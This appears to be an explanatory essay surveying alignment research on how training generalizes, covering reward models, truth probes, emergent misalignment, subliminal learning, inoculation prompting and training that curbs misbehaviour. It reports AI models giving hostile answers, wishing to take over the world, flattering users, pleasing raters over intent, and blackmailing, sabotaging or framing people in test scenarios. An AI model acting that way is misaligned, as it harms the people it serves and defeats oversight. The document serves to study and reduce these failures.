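One probing test offered a reward for disobedience. In a simplified version, a user asks for an animal that barks, forbids capital letters, and mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often gave the disobedient response the higher score. They also scored accurate answers higher when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones, and favoured answers that repeated common human misconceptions. The models that did well on extreme shifts made these mistakes too, so their success with history or Spanish was poor evidence that they had learned to judge whether a response follows instructions.

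### Did the reward models prefer likely text?

Clymer and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with a baseline that picks whichever response is more probable under the pretrained model. The fine-tuned model matched this baseline on 70% of the target examples, but matched the correct answers on only 66%. It also tended to do well on the same targets as the baseline, with a correlation of 0.7.

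There is only weak evidence that the training data taught this preference. Good responses were often the more probable ones there too, but if the model had learned the preference from them, it should have copied the baseline's mistakes most closely after training on sources where the baseline did well. The correlation was only 0.2. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that features common in pretraining text, such as an agreeable human character, are more salient to the model, but they consider their evidence weak. If they are right, this is a clear example of a model's prior determining which rule it learns when several fit the labels equally well.

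They then collected 15 of the hardest shifts and compared seven ways of training on the source data. They scored each method by dividing its improvement over the baseline by the accuracy the model could reach with target data. The maximum possible score was about 48%. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 4%, and the best method scored 12%. The best method reads a direction for "good response" from the model's activations, but its accuracy was near or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts.

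Researchers tested truthfulness by turning each judgment into a yes/no question about whether the response followed the instruction, then looking for a direction in the activations that represented the true answer. Contrast-consistent search scored 4% on this test, and a related method scored 9%. Rephrasing the task as a question of truth therefore did not reliably separate instruction-following from other features.

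Larger models did better on the extreme shifts but not on the probing ones. The models differed in size by only about a factor of ten, and all are from 2023, so this is weak evidence about much larger ones. The measure of capability is also imperfect, because training on the target can teach a new skill as well as bring out one the model already has. People can judge all the tasks, so a model that perfectly simulated a human would pass the whole test.

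### Honesty and the model's own beliefs

More recent work suggests that models represent truth in both general and narrow ways. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tests linear probes on five kinds of truth, including facts, logic, ethics and what is true within a story. Probes trained on one kind mostly worked on the others but failed on sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all of these together, including sycophantic lying, did well on all of them.

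This fits the reward-model results quite well. A direction that works for every kind of truth evidently exists, but a probe trained on one kind won't necessarily find it. The training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot also moved sycophantic lying further from the other kinds. So a developer who trained a probe on plain facts and tested it on logic and ethics could reasonably conclude that it detects truth in general, when it might still miss sycophantic lies.

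*Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes an experiment that separates the truth from what the model believes. The researchers fine-tuned models to admit their mistakes when asked whether an earlier answer was true, and this made them more honest in other situations too. They then repeated the training on very hard questions that the model always got wrong, usually with the same answer each time, so the model presumably believed that answer.

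The wider gain in honesty mostly disappeared when the training admissions were true but contradicted what the model believed. Much of the gain came back when the admissions were false but matched what the model believed.

A plausible interpretation is that the model learns "report what you believe" only from examples in which the label matches its belief. If so, even a correct label is an example of saying something false, as far as the model can tell, when the model disbelieves it. This would be a problem for people supervising a model that knows more than they do, because each of their mistakes would also be such an example, and they wouldn't know which labels to remove.

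### From easy questions to hard ones

If people can label only easy questions, a lot depends on whether training on them carries over to hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that it largely does. Their main model was the pretrained Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, and they usually gave it eight or ten worked examples in the prompt. They measured accuracy on hard questions after no examples, easy examples and hard examples, then calculated

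supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

This works like the performance gap recovered (PGR) in the weak-to-strong experiments, but the baseline is the same model's score without examples instead of the weak supervisor's score.

Hase and colleagues used several human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Easy examples recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap on all of them. High-school science questions, for instance, were about as useful as college ones for answering college questions. Much easier examples helped less. For the same college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%.

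Easy examples can even be the better choice, since experts are expensive and make mistakes on hard questions. Hase and colleagues assumed that labeling a hard question costs twice as much as labeling an easy one, and found that spending the same budget on easy questions usually gave higher accuracy on hard ones. Training on easy questions also did better when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

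The examples did more than show the format, since trivial questions in the same format had a different effect from real school questions. Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples bring out an internal representation of truth, which wouldn't depend on how hard a question is.

That would favor the direct translator, but the experiment doesn't distinguish it from the simulator. Experts had already written down an answer to every test question, so giving the true answer and giving the answer an expert would write should produce the same results. Hase and colleagues also could not rule out that the model had seen some of the test questions in pretraining.

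### A challenge from 2025

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, came to a much less optimistic conclusion. They measured difficulty by how thousands of language models had performed on each question, using a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

The calculation estimates every model's ability and every question's difficulty together. A model whose ability exceeds a question's difficulty by 2 should answer it correctly 88% of the time. The difficulty estimates correlated only weakly with most human measures of difficulty. A set of questions that people find hard therefore probably contains many that are easy for models, which could have made easy-to-hard generalization look better than it is.

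Kordi and colleagues sorted the questions in each of six collections into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. The models improved mostly at neighbouring levels. A 14-billion-weight Qwen model trained on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, improved on other easy questions, but the benefit faded quickly on questions from the harder half. Fine-tuning sometimes made a model worse at questions much easier or harder than those it was trained on. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either.

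However, the two studies measure different things. Kordi and colleagues report how much training changed a model's score, not how that change compares with the gain from training on hard examples. Their models had also already been instruction-tuned, so there may have been little ability left for further training to bring out. On ARC, a set of school science questions, training on one difficulty level changed scores on the others by almost nothing. Each level had only 117 questions, and five passes through so few could easily do some harm. Their result is a good reason to distrust human difficulty ratings, but it doesn't overturn what Hase and colleagues found for models that had only been pretrained.

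The training method may also explain part of the disagreement. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on small planning problems improved performance on larger ones with every method tested except plain supervised fine-tuning, the method Kordi and colleagues used. Reinforcement learning generalized best. But when the same kind of problem appeared in a different representation, the gain was close to zero or negative. A developer who tests only harder versions of the training problems would therefore miss failures on familiar problems presented in a new form.

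### Training several classifiers and choosing one

If the labels fit several rules, a developer can try to learn all of them and choose afterwards. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) developed a method for this, called *Diversify and Disambiguate*. It needs labelled examples and also unlabelled ones from the new setting, such as pictures of dogs in parks. The method has two stages:

1. Train several classifiers on top of one shared network. Each has to fit the labelled examples, but the training also penalizes them for giving related answers on the unlabelled ones.
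2. Find unlabelled examples on which the classifiers disagree, get correct labels for a few of them, and keep the classifier that does best.

The penalty is the mutual information between two classifiers' predictions, or how many bits of information one prediction provides about the other. Another term keeps each classifier's mix of predicted labels close to a realistic mix, so that no classifier can differ from the rest just by labeling every dog a husky.

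In the husky example, one classifier might rely on the shape of the dog and the other on the snow. One labelled picture of a husky on grass is then enough to choose between them. The first stage narrows an enormous space of rules to a short list, much as Burns hoped to do with truth-like features, and labels are needed only to choose from that list.

If the right rule isn't on the list, the second stage selects a wrong one. With two classifiers, the developer might not notice. When they disagree on a yes/no question, one of them must match the label, so a single label will select one even if the first relies on snow and the second on the colour of the sky. More labels would expose the problem, because a rule that is right 60% of the time has only a 0.6% chance of getting ten random examples all right.

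The penalty can keep the right rule or its most important rival off the list. Suppose half the answers are yes and the fallible grader is wrong on one question in twenty. The true answer and the grader's answer then share about 0.71 of a possible 1 bit of information. The penalty for learning this pair is large, so training will tend towards rules that agree only about half the time. The method works best when the rival rules are uncorrelated in the unlabelled examples, as in a set of pictures where huskies appear on grass as often as on snow. To build such a set for the grader, the developer would need some idea of where the grader goes wrong.

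Someone also has to be able to label the disputed examples, which is impossible for the diamond when the tampering fools everyone.

### Letting people judge the rules

Barnes describes a proposal that uses human judgment about the rules themselves. In a simplified version, the developer searches for the written instructions z with the highest

score(z) = log(prior plausibility of z to a person) + sum of log(probability a person following z gives each training label)

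The snow rule and the wolf-like-dog rule fit the training labels equally well, so their second terms are the same. The first term favours the wolf-like-dog rule, because people know that a dog's breed doesn't depend on the ground it's standing on. People then use the winning instructions to label the new pictures, and a model learns from those labels. In practice, models would imitate people's judgments throughout, because the search would involve too many candidates for people to assess.

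The method in effect replaces the network's prior with a human one, which helps only if people can understand the best rule. Barnes doubts that words can convey everything a vision model knows, and calls the method more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Christiano and colleagues raise a more basic problem, which is that the instructions that predict best might describe the world without familiar concepts such as diamonds. People then couldn't use those instructions to answer questions about diamonds.

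### Is "just be helpful" a likely generalization?

The same ambiguity arises for a model's aims. Developers want an assistant that does what people intend, but they reward what people rate highly. Alignment researchers Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano have argued at length about which of these aims a model would learn.

Ngo is fairly optimistic that training on a wide range of instructions will provide enough examples to specify the concept of following them. In training, the model reads the instructions and can ask the person to clarify them, but it need not see the ratings, so it seems more natural to him for the model to aim for what the person wants than for high ratings. He accepts that a model aiming for high ratings would do better whenever it could fool the rater. But he argues that the model won't be good at fooling people for most of training, and that its aims may already have formed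 by the time it is.

Christiano replies that "do what the person would rate highly" is a very natural reading of "follow instructions". He says it fits the training data at least as well, and probably better, since some raters make mistakes. He also thinks that models already respond to quirks of the rating process, so they may learn about ratings earlier than Ngo expects. This seems a strong reply for a model pretrained on text about how developers train and rate AI systems, because such a model can represent both aims before its first instruction.

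They also disagree about whether people would notice the wrong aim. Ngo points out that developers and outside researchers can study a deployed system for years, far more carefully than anyone checks a single training example. A model that had learned only to please its raters would have had no practice at deceiving these investigators. Christiano thinks developers will keep adjusting their methods until the results look good in the longer evaluations too. Those evaluations still measure how things look to people, so he thinks developers can't use them to tell which techniques produce the intended aim.

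The disagreement is smaller than it may sound. Christiano says he often argues to pessimists that the chance of a good generalization, if people really try, is at least 25% or 50%, and to optimists that it is at most 50% or 75%. He compares the task to breeding animals to be friendly, which he considers plausible but challenging. He doubts that helpfulness would survive an unlimited increase in ability. He is more hopeful about a series of short steps, in which each model stays helpful long enough to help train a slightly more capable one.

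The AI researcher Jonathan Uesato is more doubtful. He is pessimistic about people who speak no French supervising a model's answers to questions about French, and more so about people supervising things that no human understands. He concedes that nobody has made a really serious attempt at this, partly because it is usually easier to hire better raters or choose a task that people can measure. But he counts the many failures of half-serious attempts as evidence against relying on good generalization.

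## Why can narrow or indirect training change behaviour far beyond its subject?

Training sometimes changes much more than the developer intended. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on ordinary programming requests paired with code that contained security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began giving hostile answers in conversations unrelated to programming. Some answers expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with human values, such as harmful or deceptive answers.

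According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in a 32-billion-weight Qwen model built for programming. It didn't appear in models that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Flawed code alone therefore can't explain the hostility, which also depended on whether the user had asked for the flaws.

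*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that experts surveyed before publication found this result highly unexpected. The study reproduced the effect in three families of models, the smallest model having half a billion weights, using other narrow sets of bad examples, namely bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Harmless examples can also cause it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) got some emergent misalignment by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

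The rate of misbehaviour varies so widely with the model, the data and the test that no single figure means much. Li, Dai and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that a version of Olmo 3.1 trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' original questions 4.5% of the time. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that simply lengthening the test prompts changes the measured rate substantially. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the rate for identical answers depends on which model judges them and on its cutoff for counting an answer as misaligned.

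### Is the broad solution easier to learn?

"Give bad medical advice" fits a set of bad medical answers just as well as "be harmful" does, so the examples leave the choice between them open. One might expect a model to learn the narrower rule. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues argue that training finds the broad solution because it is easier to reach. They compared the two solutions on two measures:

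- **Efficiency** is how well a solution fits the training data for a given size of change to the weights. If the narrow solution needs a change twice as large to fit equally well, it is less efficient.
- **Stability** is how well a solution keeps fitting the data when someone disturbs the weights slightly.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) notes that the broad solution needed a smaller change to the weights than the narrow one and was more stable. Both properties should affect which solution gradient descent finds. Because gradient descent moves in small steps from the existing weights, it tends to find a solution that needs only a small change. It is also more likely to end up in a stable solution, since a stable solution covers a wider region of possible weights.

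The size of the update that causes emergent misalignment fits this account. Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a matrix of pretrained weights W₀ and trains only a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is the rank, and α scales the addition. For a 5,000 by 5,000 weight matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 25 million numbers, while rank-1 LoRA adjusts 10,000. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* induced broad misalignment with a single rank-1 addition, so the model can't have needed to learn much to misbehave.

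Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that fitted the data equally well but behaved better on other subjects. They found no meaningful example. In most of their experiments, the better a model fitted the narrow data, the more it misbehaved on other subjects. But they varied only the schedule, on one model and one dataset, so the runs may all have reached similar solutions.

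The broad solution is efficient and stable, but that doesn't explain why a pretrained model can reach it so easily. To explain that, we need an account of what the model learned in pretraining.

### Selecting a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining. To predict text by and about millions of people, it has to simulate them, along with fictional characters and the AI systems of science fiction. Later training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, who answers the user. All three work at Anthropic, and they acknowledge that many others had the general idea before them.

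One way to predict the effect of a training example is to ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Training should make the Assistant more like that character. This is a Bayesian odds calculation with characters as the hypotheses. Suppose a malicious programmer is ten times as likely as a conscientious one to put a security hole in code when nobody asked for one. Each such example multiplies the odds of "malicious" by ten. If the user asks for insecure code to use in a class, a conscientious programmer would write it too, so the example gives almost no evidence about character. The calculation therefore predicts hostile answers after training on the unrequested insecure code, but not after training on the code requested for a class.

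The same reasoning applies to some stranger results. Models trained to use archaic bird names later gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training contained no examples of Pangolin speaking. Training on descriptions of a character can evidently substitute in part for training on demonstrations.

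Models' internal activity also provides evidence. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found a feature in GPT-4o that became more active after training on bad examples. Strengthening this feature made the model misbehave more, and suppressing it made the model misbehave less. It also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Marks and colleagues warn that current methods may be better at finding features inherited from pretraining than features that arise later, which would make this kind of evidence look stronger than it is.

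A bigger weakness, in my judgment of the evidence, would be hard to remove: almost any behaviour suits some character.

Insecure code could come from someone malicious, careless or sarcastic, and the model doesn't predict which of these the training will select. It is also unclear why a taste for out-of-tune recorders should suggest an evil character. Marks and colleagues themselves are unsure how completely characters explain an AI assistant's behaviour.

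### Rival explanations

Li and colleagues think that misbehaviour spreads to prompts that resemble the training data, and that talk of an evil character obscures this simpler explanation. They ran the training prompts through each model before fine-tuning and averaged the activations. They then measured how far the activations for 822 other prompts lay from that average, fine-tuned the model, and had GPT-5.4 rate its answers to those prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (evil).

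The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the answer tended to be. The correlation between distance and evil ratings averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. These figures probably make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported results from the best-performing layer of the network. Still, the pattern held across many layers.

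Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice, changing only the format, and the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. They also tested whether all these models share one internal direction for misalignment. Removing the medical-advice model's own direction lowered its rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in an insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%.

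As evidence against the evil-character explanation, they point out that distance doesn't predict misbehaviour in the same way when a prompt instructs the model to be evil. The correlation then averaged −0.08 across four models, though it ranged from −0.66 to 0.69. This objection is weaker than it may appear, because an instruction to be evil applies to the whole conversation, whereas fine-tuning could change the character mainly in conversations like those in the training data. Distance also helps predict where a model will misbehave, but it doesn't explain why training on bad medical advice should lead to malice rather than to more bad advice.

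Another possibility is that fine-tuning wears away the model's earlier safety training, so it partly reverts to its pretrained behaviour. Zhang and colleagues compared the harmlessness of pretrained and misaligned models question by question and found a correlation of about 0.3 on their two larger sets of questions. The models' average scores usually differed, so reversion is at most part of the explanation. Reversion also doesn't easily explain the results of Betley and colleagues' controls, since training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user asked for, should wear away safety training too.

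Some of the effect may be more superficial than any of these accounts suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but that this depended largely on the length of the responses in the two datasets. Once the lengths matched, further training could switch the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned.

### One sentence that changes what a model learns

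Betley and colleagues' educational control suggested a remedy, which Tan and colleagues call inoculation prompting. The developer puts a short instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour in front of the training examples, fine-tunes as usual, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an inoculation prompt, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English, though often still in capitals. When the examples instead began with an instruction about capitals, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

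They then tried "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including the one about unpopular tastes. The sentence greatly reduced the broad misalignment in all three, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Its meaning mattered, since a similar sentence that mentioned code but no flaws didn't help, and neither did a meaningless string.

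Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model in general. If a model gives the next word in the training data a probability p, the loss is −ln p, and the push on that word's score is proportional to 1 − p. If the instruction raises p from 0.01 to 0.9, this factor falls from 0.99 to 0.1. The persona selection model offers a compatible explanation at a higher level, which is that an assistant that behaves badly on request is only following instructions.

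A separate paper by Wichers and colleagues with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), supports the first explanation. The more strongly an instruction brought out a trait before training, the more it tended to keep the model from learning that trait. In one test, the training rewarded answers that were playful and brief. When the instruction during training asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as it would have without the instruction, but learned almost none of the brevity. If an instruction brings out more of a trait than the training rewards, training may push the trait below its original level.

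Inoculation doesn't fully remove the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues' models still gave misaligned answers on rare occasions, and some system prompts not used in training brought the misalignment back. The models may have learned to misbehave only when something in the conversation prompts it. In GPT-4.1, the instruction about Spanish also made the model learn capitals less well, and nobody has explained why.

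### Traits hidden in numbers

In inoculation prompting, a person can read the data and see what might go wrong. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that this isn't always possible. Their experiment on subliminal learning had four steps:

1. Instruct a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as cats.
2. Have it continue lists of random numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
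3. Fine-tune a student model on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student model often picked up the teacher's animal preference, although the numbers it was trained on contained nothing about animals. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues found this only when the teacher and student came from the same base model.

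*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarizes their theoretical explanation, which depends on the two models starting from the same weights. For one small training step, the argument is short. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change t. Its outputs then differ by J × t, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to changes in the weights. If the student trains to match those outputs, with squared error as the loss, its weights change by

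s = η × Jᵀ × J × t

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

s · t = η × |J × t|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves towards the teacher whenever t affects the outputs. This is true whatever the training data is about. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different matrix, so the overlap can be positive or negative.

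In the experiment with cats, the teacher gets its preference from a prompt rather than a change in weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a finding that such a prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers.

Most tests between unrelated models have found no transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports experiments in both directions between a Qwen model and an OLMo model:

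| Animal | Qwen before | Qwen after OLMo's numbers | OLMo before | OLMo after Qwen's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Dog | 10.1% | 5.2% | 11.9% | 13.2% |
| Tiger | 8.4% | 2.6% | 11.3% | 6.2% |

Abilities can also be passed on this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model became better at counting letters by training on answers from a copy of itself that had been trained to count them. Nemotron, a model from another family, scored 9.8% before the same training and 9.5% after it.

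However, a shared origin may not be necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* varied the models' starting weights, pretraining text, size and design, and found that none of these had to match for transfer to occur. Transfer sometimes worked in only one direction between two models. Perhaps models that learn from similar text become similar enough for a weaker version of the effect.

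Subliminal learning is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared in open models when they fine-tuned all the weights, and that with LoRA it was weak at very low and very high ranks. It also depended heavily on context. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model, using a system prompt that called the Qwen model ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 0.9% with Qwen's usual prompt. Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether the same limits apply there.

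### Training on advice, principles and stories

If training can spread bad behaviour so widely, it should be able to spread good behaviour too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Their tests put a model in a fictional situation where it could reach its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases on average.

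They first trained the model on situations much like the test, using only examples in which it behaved well, but this helped surprisingly little. Examples that also included good ethical reasons worked far better. In the most efficient training data, the *user* faced the dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. The table gives the amounts of data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

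| Further training | Amount | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in cases like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice also improved the model's behaviour on a separate, broader audit more than training on cases like the test did. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on cases like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such cases.

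Three million tokens is a small amount of data, but it carried a strong signal because another copy of Claude had rewritten every answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that rewriting, the model still misbehaved in 19% of cases, so the quality of the reasons evidently mattered much more than the number of examples.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, none of which demonstrated how to act in the tests. Training on a large set of these texts lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. This is close to what the persona selection model would predict, since the documents describe the character that the trained model is supposed to play. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the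 AI in the test had a name other than Claude, so part of its good behaviour may have depended on playing that character.

After this training, the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models don't fully identify with the character. They are also unsure what makes the stories work, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have the same effect.

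### Ten failures and 2,400 examples

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner further tested how far such training spreads. They had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to get around safety training. The score on each benchmark was the improvement over the untrained model, as a share of the largest improvement possible.

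The agents worked on three to five benchmarks for each failure and tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the geometric mean is zero, so a method had to help on all of them.

The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for flattery) and 96% (for exploiting loopholes in a task). They also helped on a benchmark that the agents had never seen and on larger models. When the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize. About three quarters of the methods trained the small model on its own answers, and the rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model. The small models must therefore have already been capable of much of the better behaviour.

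Chen and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found roughly 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the gap on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the new procedure is about 15,000 times more efficient than its usual one.

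That comparison favours the new procedure. Sonnet 5 chose the best of more than 50 attempts by their scores on the same kind of audit, whereas Anthropic's usual training has to address many problems besides these ten. The early version had also received some alignment training. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would persist through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

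### Why some training spreads and some doesn't

Good behaviour does not always generalize as easily as these results may suggest. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases like the test lowered misbehaviour on the test but not on separate automated audits, and they warn that such training may not generalize well to other situations. The effects of narrow training on bad behaviour, by contrast, can spread widely.

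Part of the apparent conflict comes from different standards of success. An experiment on emergent misalignment succeeds if a few percent of answers to unrelated questions turn hostile, because the rate before training was close to zero. A developer who wants a safe model needs nearly every answer to be good. Kutasov and colleagues were disappointed when their first attempt changed the rate of misbehaviour by seven percentage points, which would be a striking result in an experiment on emergent misalignment.

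How surprising an example is probably matters too. If a model already behaves well in 78% of cases, another example of good behaviour carries only log₂(1/0.78), or about 0.36 bits, of information. An action the model would take 1% of the time carries 6.6 bits. Bad examples therefore change a well-behaved model more than good ones do. Consistent with this, Kutasov and colleagues report that placing an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved answers during training reduced misbehaviour further, which is inoculation in reverse.

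The examples also have to distinguish between a broad rule and a narrow one. A model that turns down a chance to commit blackmail might be following a principle, or it might have learned what to do in that sort of test. An explanation of why blackmail is wrong fits the principle much better than the narrow rule. Similarly, security holes in code suggest something about the programmer only if nobody asked for them.

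Finally, a model can learn to behave differently in different contexts if the training data contain a cue. The wolf-loving student showed its preference only with the right system prompt, and Li and colleagues' models misbehaved less in contexts less like their training data. Most of Claude's safety training at the time of Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats, and it didn't carry over well to situations where the model could use tools. Adding descriptions of tools to those chats improved behaviour in the tests, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. This kind of variety makes a model less likely to learn to behave well only in chats.

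These explanations are plausible, but no experiment has yet distinguished between them. The studies of bad behaviour and of good behaviour use different models, amounts of data and tests. A fair comparison would train the same model on good and bad examples that are equally surprising and in the same format, then use the same questions to measure how far each change spreads.
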